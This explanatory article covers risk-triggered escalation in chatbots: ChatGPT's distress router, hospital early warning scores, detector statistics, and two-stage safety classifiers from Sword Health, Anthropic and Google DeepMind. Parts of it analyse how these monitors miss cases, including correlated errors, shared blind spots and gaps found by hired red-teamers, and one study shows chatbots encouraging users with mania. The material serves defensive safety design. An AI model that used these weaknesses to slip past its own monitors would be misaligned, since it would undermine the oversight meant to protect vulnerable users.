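# Risk-triggered escalation to more capable AI models: how to build it, how it fails, and whether it changes outcomes

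## What risk-triggered escalation is

Risk-triggered escalation is a safety system that scans AI chat conversations for signs of serious danger and passes those it flags to a stronger model, a stricter check or a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a version since September 2025, which sends some messages from people in distress to a different model from the one they picked. Hospitals have used the same kind of system for decades. Nurses measure a ward patient's vital signs and add the results up into a score, and doctors come to the bedside if the score is high.

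Every risk-triggered escalation system has a detector, a threshold and a responder. The detector is a classifier or score that estimates how likely a conversation is to involve serious risk. When the estimate reaches the threshold, which is a set level, the responder takes over. The responder may be another model, an added set of instructions, a human reviewer, a parent or a clinical team.

A system can also respond to risk by switching to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. A person in distress needs better help, but a company has reason to offer less capability when the user may be the source of the danger, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, moves some flagged requests to a less capable model and tells the user when it does.

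### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI built its router to sort questions by difficulty, not to detect people in danger. The router launched with GPT-5 in August 2025, when ChatGPT began to run on several models with a hidden switch between them (Fortune, 2025). It sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune that combining models in this way goes back to about 2018.

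OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced a plan to use the switch for people in distress. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, regardless of which model the person had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models partly because they spend longer on the context before they reply. In the company's tests, these models, which it trains with a method called deliberative alignment, also followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted users' attempts to talk them out of the rules. Both are reasons to expect a better reply, but the post included no evidence about what happens to the people who receive one.

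Within four weeks OpenAI was testing the switch on live conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the test in a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. ChatGPT routed each message separately and changed models only temporarily, so a user could get a reply about a bereavement from the substitute model, then ask about a recipe and get a reply from the original. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Otherwise, The Decoder reported, users got no notice of the switch, and some of them objected. The trigger was also broader than the example in OpenAI's plan, which was acute distress. Turley spoke of conversations that "touch on sensitive and emotional topics", which must be a far larger class.

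On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, when a user had selected a non-reasoning model or the Auto setting, which let the router choose. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5 Instant had been retrained and now handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and it replied sooner. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the same arrangement. By the end of the month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described the receiving models only as "safer".

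In a system of this kind, a "stronger" responder has to be better at the task the detector has flagged, which here is answering somebody in distress. General ability is only a rough guide to that. GPT-5 Thinking is the obvious choice over GPT-5 Instant for a difficult proof, but not necessarily for this task. Speed also matters, because a person in crisis may not wait for a slow answer.

Since then OpenAI has removed most of the router's original function but kept its use for safety. In December 2025 it ended automatic switching to a reasoning model for people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. In March 2026 it made the feature an optional setting for subscribers on higher plans, and on 14 September 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from the individual plans, Plus and Pro. According to the note on that last change, ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", and OpenAI's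 *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, confirms this.

How the safety switch works now is much less clear. Neither page names the signs that trigger it or the model that takes over. The October 2025 arrangement must have changed, because OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that one model now gives Plus and Pro users both instant answers and deeper reasoning, so a safety switch on those plans might change only how long that model thinks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, attributes better handling of distress to training and to short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next, but does not mention the router. Outsiders can therefore examine only the autumn 2025 design.

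### The hospital original

An early warning score is a number computed from a patient's vital signs that triggers closer care when it is high. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual measurements as breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood oxygen level and level of consciousness. In the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, the nurse gives each measurement no points if it is normal and up to three if it is far from normal, adds two if the patient is receiving extra oxygen, and totals the points.

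A hypothetical patient is being monitored with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) two days after an operation. She is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), her blood oxygen is 94 per cent (1), her systolic blood pressure is 105 (1) and her pulse is 95 (1). Her temperature is normal, she is fully alert and she is breathing ordinary air, all of which add no points. None of those readings would be alarming alone, but a total of 5 typically prompts closer monitoring. Two hours later she has become drowsy, while the other readings are the same. Any loss of alertness adds 3 points, bringing her score to 8. At 7 or more, the hospital calls for an urgent clinical review or an emergency response.

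Pospíšil and colleagues distinguish an early warning score, which is a number, from an early warning system, which combines that number with a protocol for who must come to the patient and how soon. The score alone does not help the patient. The same distinction applies to a chatbot. A company that reports only how accurately its classifier recognises suicidal messages has described the score but not the protocol for responding to those messages.

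Hospital doctors describe such a system as having two halves, detection and response. *Predictive powers of the Modified Early Warning Score* (Ahn, Jung and colleagues, 2020) calls them the afferent arm, which finds patients at risk, and the efferent arm, which examines and treats them. For detection at the researchers' hospital, Asan Medical Center in Seoul, software screened electronic records for measurements past preset limits, and doctors and nurses could also call for help on their own judgement. Of the 6,729 calls in the study, the software raised 52 per cent and the staff 48 per cent. The response came from a rapid response team, which is called to ward patients who are getting worse. Every shift had at least one intensive care doctor, one junior doctor and two dedicated nurses.

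Nearly half of the calls at Asan came through that second channel, from somebody who could see the patient. A chatbot's detector usually has only the text to work from, and nobody who can see the user is there to overrule it.

Detection and response can each fail while the other works. Ahn and colleagues mention low-risk patients whom a score wrongly marks as high-risk, which is a detection failure. They also mention high-risk patients who get too little treatment because the hospital lacks staff or beds, a response failure that improving the score would not fix.

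### Four measures of a detector

The Seoul figures also help define the four numbers people use to judge a detector. The researchers calculated each patient's NEWS at the time of the call, then checked who died within 28 days. If a death counts as a real case and a NEWS of 7 or more counts as a flag, the patients fall into four groups.

| | Died within 28 days | Survived 28 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
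| Flagged (NEWS 7 or more) | 1,360 | 3,298 | 4,658 |
| Not flagged (NEWS below 7) | 357 | 1,714 | 2,071 |
| Total | 1,717 | 5,012 | 6,729 |

The base rate is the share of people in whom the risk is present, here 1,717 of 6,729 (26 per cent). Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, 1,360 of 1,717 (79 per cent). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, 1,714 of 5,012 (34 per cent). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real cases, 1,360 of 4,658 (29 per cent).

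These results are poor partly because the hospital had already sent its team to every patient. Even the survivors had an average NEWS of 7.8, so the score could do little to distinguish them from the patients who died. The score does better in emergency departments, where patients vary more. Researchers often measure this by the probability that a patient who died had a higher score than one who lived, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Ahn and colleagues found 0.60 for death within 28 days. Pospíšil and colleagues report 0.88 for death within 24 hours among emergency patients, though death within 24 hours is easier to predict. A detector's performance figures apply to the population and outcome used to measure them, and may not hold for others.

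Positive predictive value is the most fragile of the four, because it depends directly on the base rate. Write b for the base rate, and the formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) ÷ (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

The second term in the denominator counts the false flags, and it grows as real cases become rarer. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If sensitivity and specificity are both 99 per cent, testing 10,000 people will almost certainly find the one who is ill, but it will also flag about 100 who are not. Ahn and colleagues note that between 5 and 9 per cent of patients on general hospital wards deteriorate. The signs that a chatbot company looks for are much rarer, so a detector that works well on a ward could overwhelm a chatbot's reviewers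 with false flags.

### The chain from a flag to a benefit

All four measures concern the detecting half. Whether anybody is better off depends on a longer chain, which is easiest to see as a multiplication:

people helped = conversations × base rate × sensitivity × share acted on in time × reduction in harm.

Each factor after the first is a share of what remains after the earlier factors. The reduction in harm, for instance, applies only to people whom the detector flagged and the responder reached. It is the rate at which they would have come to harm without escalation minus the rate at which they do with it.

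This example applies the chain to a million users in one week, counting one conversation each. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, which gives a base rate of 0.0015, or 1,500 people. A good detector, with an assumed sensitivity of 0.92, would flag 1,380 of them. If the responder acts in time in 80 per cent of flagged cases, that leaves 1,104 people. If one in ten of those avoids a harm that would otherwise have happened, about 110 people are helped.

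The last two numbers, 0.8 and 0.1, are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the reduction in harm is 0.01, the same system helps 11 people, and if it is 0.3, it helps 331. A perfect detector would raise the original 110 only to 120, so a team that has already reached a sensitivity of 0.92 has less to gain from improving its classifier than from improving any other factor.

The chain also gives the number of missed cases, meaning real cases that got no adequate response, whether or not the detector flagged them. Of the 396 in the example, the detector did not flag 120 and the responder failed to act in time on the other 276, so an audit of only the unflagged conversations would find fewer than a third of the missed cases.

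If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero. A detector that recognises only English has a sensitivity of zero for a user who writes in Tagalog, so escalation can't help that user, however good the responder is. If flags sit in a queue until a reviewer opens it on Monday, the share acted on in time is zero for everyone whose crisis came on Saturday. The last factor is the easiest to overlook because it can be zero even when the detector fires, the switch happens and the reply is good. Escalation adds nothing if the model already in the conversation would have answered just as well as the one that replaces it.

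ChatGPT came close to that position in October 2025. If the retrained GPT-5 Instant matched GPT-5 Thinking on these messages, moving a distressed user from Instant to Thinking could no longer help much, though rerouting could still help people who had chosen an older model. As the default model improves, switching models adds less, and the case for escalation depends more on responders that can do what no chatbot reply can, such as a person who telephones. The last factor can even be negative, if someone takes the sudden change of voice as a rebuff and stops talking.

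The chain counts only benefits, so it leaves out specificity. At a specificity of 99 per cent, the million conversations would produce 9,985 false flags alongside the 1,380 true ones. When a model responds, the false flags use computing time and annoy some users. When the responder is a person, they have to review more than 11,000 flags a week, about seven in eight of them false, and this delays the urgent ones and lowers the share acted on in time.

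## Detecting risk in a conversation and checking the flag

To count a detector's false flags, you first have to define a true one. This is fairly easy on a hospital ward, where patients' records show whether they died within 28 days. But whether a chat message shows a risk of suicide is a matter of judgement, and qualified people disagree.

### What counts as risk

The digital health company Sword Health has built a safety layer for chatbots that people use for emotional support. It sorts each user message into one of three classes: safe, self-harm and harm to others (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*). Self-harm covers suicidal thoughts, plans and preparation, questions about methods, and worsening self-injury. Harm to others covers threats, violence, and signs of abuse or neglect of a child or dependent adult. The danger must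 be current or in the future, so a message about a suicide attempt ten years ago does not count as self-harm unless something suggests that the risk has returned.

Five licensed psychologists applied these definitions to 662 simulated conversations, with either three or all five reading each one. They agreed more about whole conversations than about single turns, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 for conversations and 0.60 for turns, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They usually agreed that somebody was at risk and often picked the same turn as the point where the risk began. When they picked different turns, their choices were about two turns apart.

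Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, is higher for turns (0.88) than for conversations (0.80), the reverse of alpha. Both statistics correct for chance agreement but estimate it differently. Most turns are plainly safe, so two psychologists who mark nearly everything safe will agree nearly all the time. That kind of agreement raises AC1 much more than alpha. Alpha is more useful here because the hard part is agreeing on the few turns that show risk.

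Experts seem to find it even harder to agree on what the chatbot should say than on whether the user is in danger. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and 71 to 77 per cent would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

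In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), the same two raters assigned each of 94 items to one of seven categories and judged whether the reply handled crisis resources properly. They agreed on the category for 81 items and on crisis resources for 80. Raters are much more likely to agree by chance on a yes-or-no question than on a choice of seven, so after correction for chance (Cohen's kappa), agreement was 0.79 on the category and 0.59 on crisis resources.

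A developer has to turn these disagreements into a single label for each conversation before testing a detector. Areias and colleagues labelled a conversation as at risk if any psychologist flagged any turn in it. This is sensible when missing a case could mean a death, but it makes the label depend on how many people read the conversation. A borderline conversation that one psychologist in five would flag has a 49 per cent chance of being labelled at risk with three readers and a 67 per cent chance with five. If the label went by majority vote among three readers, the chance would be 10 per cent. Whether a detector is scored as correct for not flagging this conversation therefore depends on the number of readers and the rule for combining their judgments, even though the user's messages are the same.

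More detailed definitions make labels more consistent, at least when the raters are language models. According to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a long written specification for each category cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Human annotators followed the same documents less faithfully and tended to fall back on intuition. Consistent labels can still be inaccurate, because if the specification draws the line in the wrong place, every model that follows it will misjudge the same people.

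### One message, one conversation or several

A developer also has to decide how much text the detector scores at once. Scoring messages one by one lowers the base rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but only 0.05 per cent of messages contain such signs, even when implicit ones are counted.

It also has less information. Suppose a user writes, "Thanks, I've sorted everything out now." This is harmless after a discussion of a tax return, but alarming after an hour in which the user has talked about feeling hopeless and giving away a beloved dog. The detector can tell these apart only if it reads the earlier messages.

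The Sword Health system does read them, but its results still depend heavily on whether conversations or turns are counted. It caught 92 per cent of the conversations that contained risk but only 57 per cent of the individual turns that did. The conversation figure matters more for escalation because one flag is enough to bring in the responder, though help comes late if the system misses the first risky turn. On average, the system first flagged a conversation 1.9 turns after the earliest psychologist did. The median delay was zero, so most flags were on time and a minority were several turns late.

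Scoring every turn increases the chance of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor's false-alarm risk as the probability that it fires at any step of a safe sequence, and this grows with the number of steps. If its mistakes fell at random, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe turns would flag 13 per cent of safe conversations lasting 14 turns, the average length of the Sword Health conversations. The Sword Health system wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of safe turns but only 15 per cent of safe conversations, compared with the 44 per cent expected if its mistakes had fallen at random. Some of the false flags were bunched together, and others fell on harmless turns in conversations that did contain risk.

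#### Risk in the chatbot's replies

Danger can come from the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a system called SIM-VAIL. A language model played users with one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky action. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to nine chatbots three times, which made 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model then scored each turn from 1 to 10 for how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

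The scores tended to rise as the conversations went on, and they rose fastest with users simulating mania or psychosis. The conversations fell into four groups: the risk stayed low, climbed gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. In one of the researchers' examples, a user with mania describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep. The chatbot is enthusiastic, the user feels encouraged and sleeps even less, and the user's next message is more ambitious, though no single reply would look like a serious failure.

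A detector that looks only for suicidal statements from the user would probably find nothing there. To catch it, the detector has to score the replies as well and compare them with what the user has said about themselves. The study does not show how common such conversations are, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to probe for failures. Most of the newer chatbots did better than the older ones. But the rise over turns is a good reason not to rely on testing single messages.

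#### Risk across conversations

People can also start a new chat. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long to consider it.

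OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations that imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. Within one long conversation, performance improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these gains are hard to interpret. A 50 per cent improvement could take the model from 40 safe replies in 100 to 60, or from 60 to 90. The gains also combine better detection with better replies, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use the context more carefully at the same time.

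The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Inaccuracy matters here because a wrong note about a user can affect every conversation in which ChatGPT uses it, whereas a detector that misreads one message makes only one mistake. Users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, so any such harm was not visible in everyday chats.

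#### Forecasting

If risk builds gradually, a detector might be able to warn before the first unsafe turn. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, a system built to do this. After each exchange, RECAST converts the text into a list of numbers and compares it with the last few exchanges and with a memory of the whole conversation. It uses the current state and how that state has changed since the previous turn to estimate the probability that the first unsafe turn will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three. It warns when the probability of an unsafe turn within three turns passes a threshold.

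RECAST predicted 88.3 per cent of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3 per cent of harmless conversations. Both the recent exchanges and the longer memory contributed. Without the memory, it predicted 80.8 per cent of the failures and its false-alarm rate rose to 18.3 per cent. In conversations of eight turns or more, it predicted 93.2 per cent of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 19.3 per cent. It added about 48 milliseconds to each reply, or 1.4 per cent of the chatbot's response time.

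These results come from staged misuse, in which a simulated user works step by step towards something the chatbot should refuse to provide. Someone in distress usually has no such plan, and their state can change because of something outside the conversation, such as a phone call. Also, half of the conversations in the dataset were harmful. If only 0.15 per cent were harmful, the same error rates would give about 93 false warnings for every correct one. Warnings this unreliable could still justify having another model check the conversation, if the check costs little and does not disturb the user.

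### A light screen and a slower check

The second check is a slower, more capable model that reviews a flag before anything else happens. In the Sword Health system, the first check, or screen, is a classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads each new message together with all the earlier ones. The developers tuned it to miss as few cases as possible and accepted false flags in exchange. Its flags only trigger the second check.

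GPT-5-chat does the second check, following a written escalation policy. It reads the flagged message in context and looks for current or future danger. It dismisses metaphor and exaggeration, past events with no sign of current risk, academic discussion, and talk about safety planning without any intent to do harm. If a user complains about deadlines and writes "this job is killing me", the screen may flag the message, but the second check should clear it. It is harder to judge a message from a user who mentions attempting suicide at nineteen. The policy doesn't treat the attempt as proof of either danger or safety, so the check looks at whether the user is describing a recovery or saying the same feelings have returned.

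When the check confirms the risk, the system adds instructions for that kind of risk to the chatbot's prompt. The psychologists judged the replies to be better with these instructions, which include asking a clarifying question before escalating if the signal is still ambiguous.

Areias and colleagues measured detection in 400 simulated conversations with the system switched on. Sensitivity was 0.92 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95) and specificity was 0.85 (0.78 to 0.91). The system never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm, so all the false alarms concerned harm to others. Performance was not measurably worse in longer conversations.

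This test was easier than real use would be. The conversations started from real posts about mental health, but GPT-5-chat turned those posts into the simulated patients' stories and also did the second check. It may understand its own prose better than a frightened person's messages. The share of flags that were correct, 92 per cent, was also high in large part because about three quarters of the study's conversations contained risk. On the other hand, the safe conversations were mostly about emotional troubles, and ordinary requests for recipes or computer code would set off far fewer false flags.

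The researchers also tried the system on two sets of text written by people. Aegis 2.0, from NVIDIA, consists of single prompts, and CRADLE Bench consists of Reddit posts about mental health. For these sets, they reported results with and without the second check. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the system flags, or 1 minus specificity.

| Test set | System | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
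|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Screen alone | 88.8% | 10.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Screen and second check | 87.7% | 1.6% |
| CRADLE Bench | Screen alone | 89.0% | 7.5% |
| CRADLE Bench | Screen and second check | 88.1% | 5.9% |

In both sets the second check lowered sensitivity by only about one percentage point. It removed 84 per cent of the false flags in Aegis but only 21 per cent in CRADLE Bench, a reduction small enough to be chance. It probably helped less in CRADLE Bench because the Reddit posts there come from people who really are unhappy. A better model can correct a screen that mistakes a figure of speech for a threat, but a post full of despair with no current danger in it may mislead both models.

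### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose that a screen flags 95 per cent of real cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A second check confirms 95 per cent of real cases and 2 per cent of harmless ones. The system escalates only when both fire. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by the screen makes a mistake by the check no more likely, the rates multiply:

sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

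false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The system loses about five points of sensitivity but eliminates 98 per cent of its false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer security, states the same rule in terms of likelihood ratios. A detector's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 19 for this screen and 47.5 for this check. The ratios multiply when the two run in sequence, so a flag that passes both raises the odds of real danger by a factor of about 900 (19 × 47.5).

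Shared errors change this quickly. If r is the correlation between the two detectors' verdicts on harmless conversations, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates, the combined rate is

f₁f₂ + r × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)).

When r is zero, this equals the simple product, 0.1 per cent, but an r of only 0.2 raises it to 0.71 per cent, about seven times as high. The table applies both values of r to the earlier example of a million conversations, 1,500 of them with real risk.

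| | Real cases | Harmless cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the screen | 1,425 | 49,925 | 2.8% |
| Confirmed, independent errors | 1,354 | 999 | 58% |
| Confirmed, correlation of 0.2 | 1,368 | 7,092 | 16% |

The strong model reads about 51,000 conversations, or 5 per cent of the traffic. More than half of the flags it confirms are real if its errors are independent of those in the initial flagging. If the errors are modestly correlated, five out of six confirmed flags are false, and a human reviewer would have nearly four times as much to read as with independent errors.

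Sensitivity rises a little when the errors are correlated, because the check then tends to miss cases that the screen had already missed. But the check never receives the 75 real cases that the screen missed, so however capable the check is, the whole system can't be more sensitive than the screen. This is why Sword Health tuned its screen to flag liberally.

Asking the same model twice is a poor substitute for a different check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out the theory for checks that tend to make the same errors. Suppose a model wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false flags on average, but half of those errors come from the 5 per cent of flags that it gets wrong every time. Requiring a second run to agree lowers the rate only to about 5.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the errors were independent, and no number of further runs will bring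 it below 5. Repetition can still remove errors that vary between runs. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, researchers began to require three positive runs out of four, up from one, when there were more false flags than clinicians could review.

Different models can share blind spots too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested having a cheap judge keep the verdicts it is confident about and pass the rest to a more expensive one. The cheap judge's confidence partly predicted its accuracy, but the mistakes the two judges shared were most frequent among its most confident verdicts, which are the ones it keeps. In the best arrangement for each set of examples, the cheap judge was right where the expensive judge was wrong on at most 14 of the cases it kept, so combining them saved money but added little else.

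*Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another company, another type of evidence, or a fixed rule that tests a property the first model can't fake. The CRADLE Bench result suggests that another model is often not enough. Sword Health's screen and check are different models of very different sizes, and most of the false flags still passed both. When the text is ambiguous, any careful reader may misjudge it. More evidence would help, and asking the user a clarifying question is one way to get it.

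A developer should measure a check's false-alarm rate on flagged conversations, because the check only receives conversations that the screen has already flagged as suspicious. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, such as the 2 per cent in the example, is a poor guide to how it will do on those.

### Two-stage classifiers for misuse

The largest published systems of this kind guard against misuse. Anthropic's system screens for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of it, and comparing them shows which parts cost the most to run.

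In the earlier version, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10 per cent to a larger one, which cost about three times as much to run. If the small classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the system costs 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The small classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that because it reads everything, so a cheaper second stage would have saved very little.

So the researchers replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which is trained to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. It computes a weighted sum of activations, the numbers a language model produces as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier of modest size. The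 probe passes 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage. This reduces the computation to about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 per cent of that needed to run the model Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7 per cent for the first generation.

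When the probe passes an exchange to the second stage, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the larger classifier. The researchers combined them because their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair did better than either alone. The probe reads the model's internal state and the classifier reads the text, so the two stages use different evidence.

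*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. It also starts with a probe, but uses two thresholds. The system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as attacks. A language model reads only the prompts in between. The Anthropic and Sword Health systems send every suspicious case to the second stage, including the obvious ones. Google's design avoids running the language model on obvious cases, but nothing corrects the probe when it wrongly scores a prompt outside the two thresholds.

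| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Probe on the model's activations | Probe on the model's activations |
| What goes to the second stage | Everything above one threshold, 5.5% of traffic | Uncertain cases between two thresholds, about 8% of prompts |
| Second stage | Classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt |
| Final decision | Weighted average of both scores | Probe if confident, otherwise Flash |
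| Computing cost | 3.5% of the previous generation's | As little as a fiftieth of running Flash on everything |

The error rates are not directly comparable, because the two companies measured different things. Anthropic ran its system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05 per cent. The second stage cleared more than 99 per cent of what the probe had flagged. On missed cases, Cunningham and colleagues report that testers whom Anthropic hired to defeat the system found a serious gap once in about 198,000 attempts. This figure does not measure the system's sensitivity, because nobody knows how those attempts compare with real ones.

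Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe on labelled test sets. Working alone, it wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary prompts and 6.7 per cent of legitimate questions about computer security. It missed 8.6 per cent of single-message attack requests and 26 per cent of those that developed over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading everything, missed the same share of single-message attacks and 13.5 per cent of the longer ones. Here too, risk that built over a conversation was harder to detect. The probe and Flash together had a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

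The researchers also tested the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage, but Flash did better at every level of cost. Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed nearly twice as many of the single-message attacks.

A false flag from Anthropic's probe does little harm to the user, because it triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic gives this as the reason the first stage can flag so much. The same reasoning applies to distress. Probes could also be used to detect distress, but only by a company that can read the model's activations. Sword Health's layer works from the text alone, so it can be added to other companies' models.

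Anthropic's training method could be especially useful for detecting distress because it uses labels for whole exchanges to train a probe that scores a reply at every point as it is written. Ordinary training would have penalised the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless whenever the exchange later became harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the points where its harm scores were highest, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens (word fragments) so that a single high score would not trigger it. A developer could use the same method to train a turn-by-turn detector of suicide risk from labels on whole conversations, which are the labels psychologists agree on most.

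## Setting the threshold

The right threshold for a detector depends on what the detector triggers, as well as on its results in accuracy tests. A threshold that suits switching between two models could be dangerous in a system that calls the police, even with the same detector and users.

### How rare the danger is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.05 per cent of messages show signs of suicide risk. It also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that these estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop.

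In the earlier example of a million conversations, a detector with 92 per cent sensitivity flagged 1,380 of the 1,500 real cases. The number of false flags depends on the detector's specificity.

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,380 | 149,775 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 1,380 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,380 | 999 | 58% |

Areias and colleagues measured the 92 and 85 per cent for Sword Health's system on simulated conversations, most of which contained risk. OpenAI's base rate comes from real users over a week, so these figures don't really belong in the same calculation. On ordinary traffic the system's specificity would probably be well above 85 per cent, but it needs to be known more precisely than that, because the table shows the share of flags that are real rising almost fivefold between specificities of 99 and 99.9 per cent.

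Few tests are large enough to measure specificity as precisely as setting a threshold requires. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) compares filters from NVIDIA, OpenAI and the health technology company Verily on Verily's own test messages. OpenAI's filter had a specificity of 99.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 99.4 to 100). Even within that range, if 0.5 per cent of messages were real crises, the share of flags that are real could be anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

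False positives also make the base rate hard to measure. If a company estimates it by counting flags, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless users, a true rate of 0.05 per cent will look like 0.15 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, but it gives no error rates for its method.

### The cost rule

A low share of real flags is not in itself a reason to raise the threshold. Let p be the probability that a conversation involves real risk. Let B be the harm that escalation averts in a real case, and C the cost of escalating a harmless one. Escalation does more good than harm on average when

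p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medical treatment, weighing the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more, but not if it were lower. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

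If a needless model switch by a chatbot does one unit of harm, C is 1. If a switch in a real case averts 199 units, the threshold is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5 per cent. A needless police visit does far more harm, because it can frighten people, put them in danger and stop them from ever confiding in a chatbot again. If it does 4,000 units of harm, and calling the police in a real case averts 6,000 units beyond what the switch averts, the threshold is 4,000 ÷ 10,000, or 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would put the two thresholds far apart, so a detector that triggers both responses needs a separate threshold for each.

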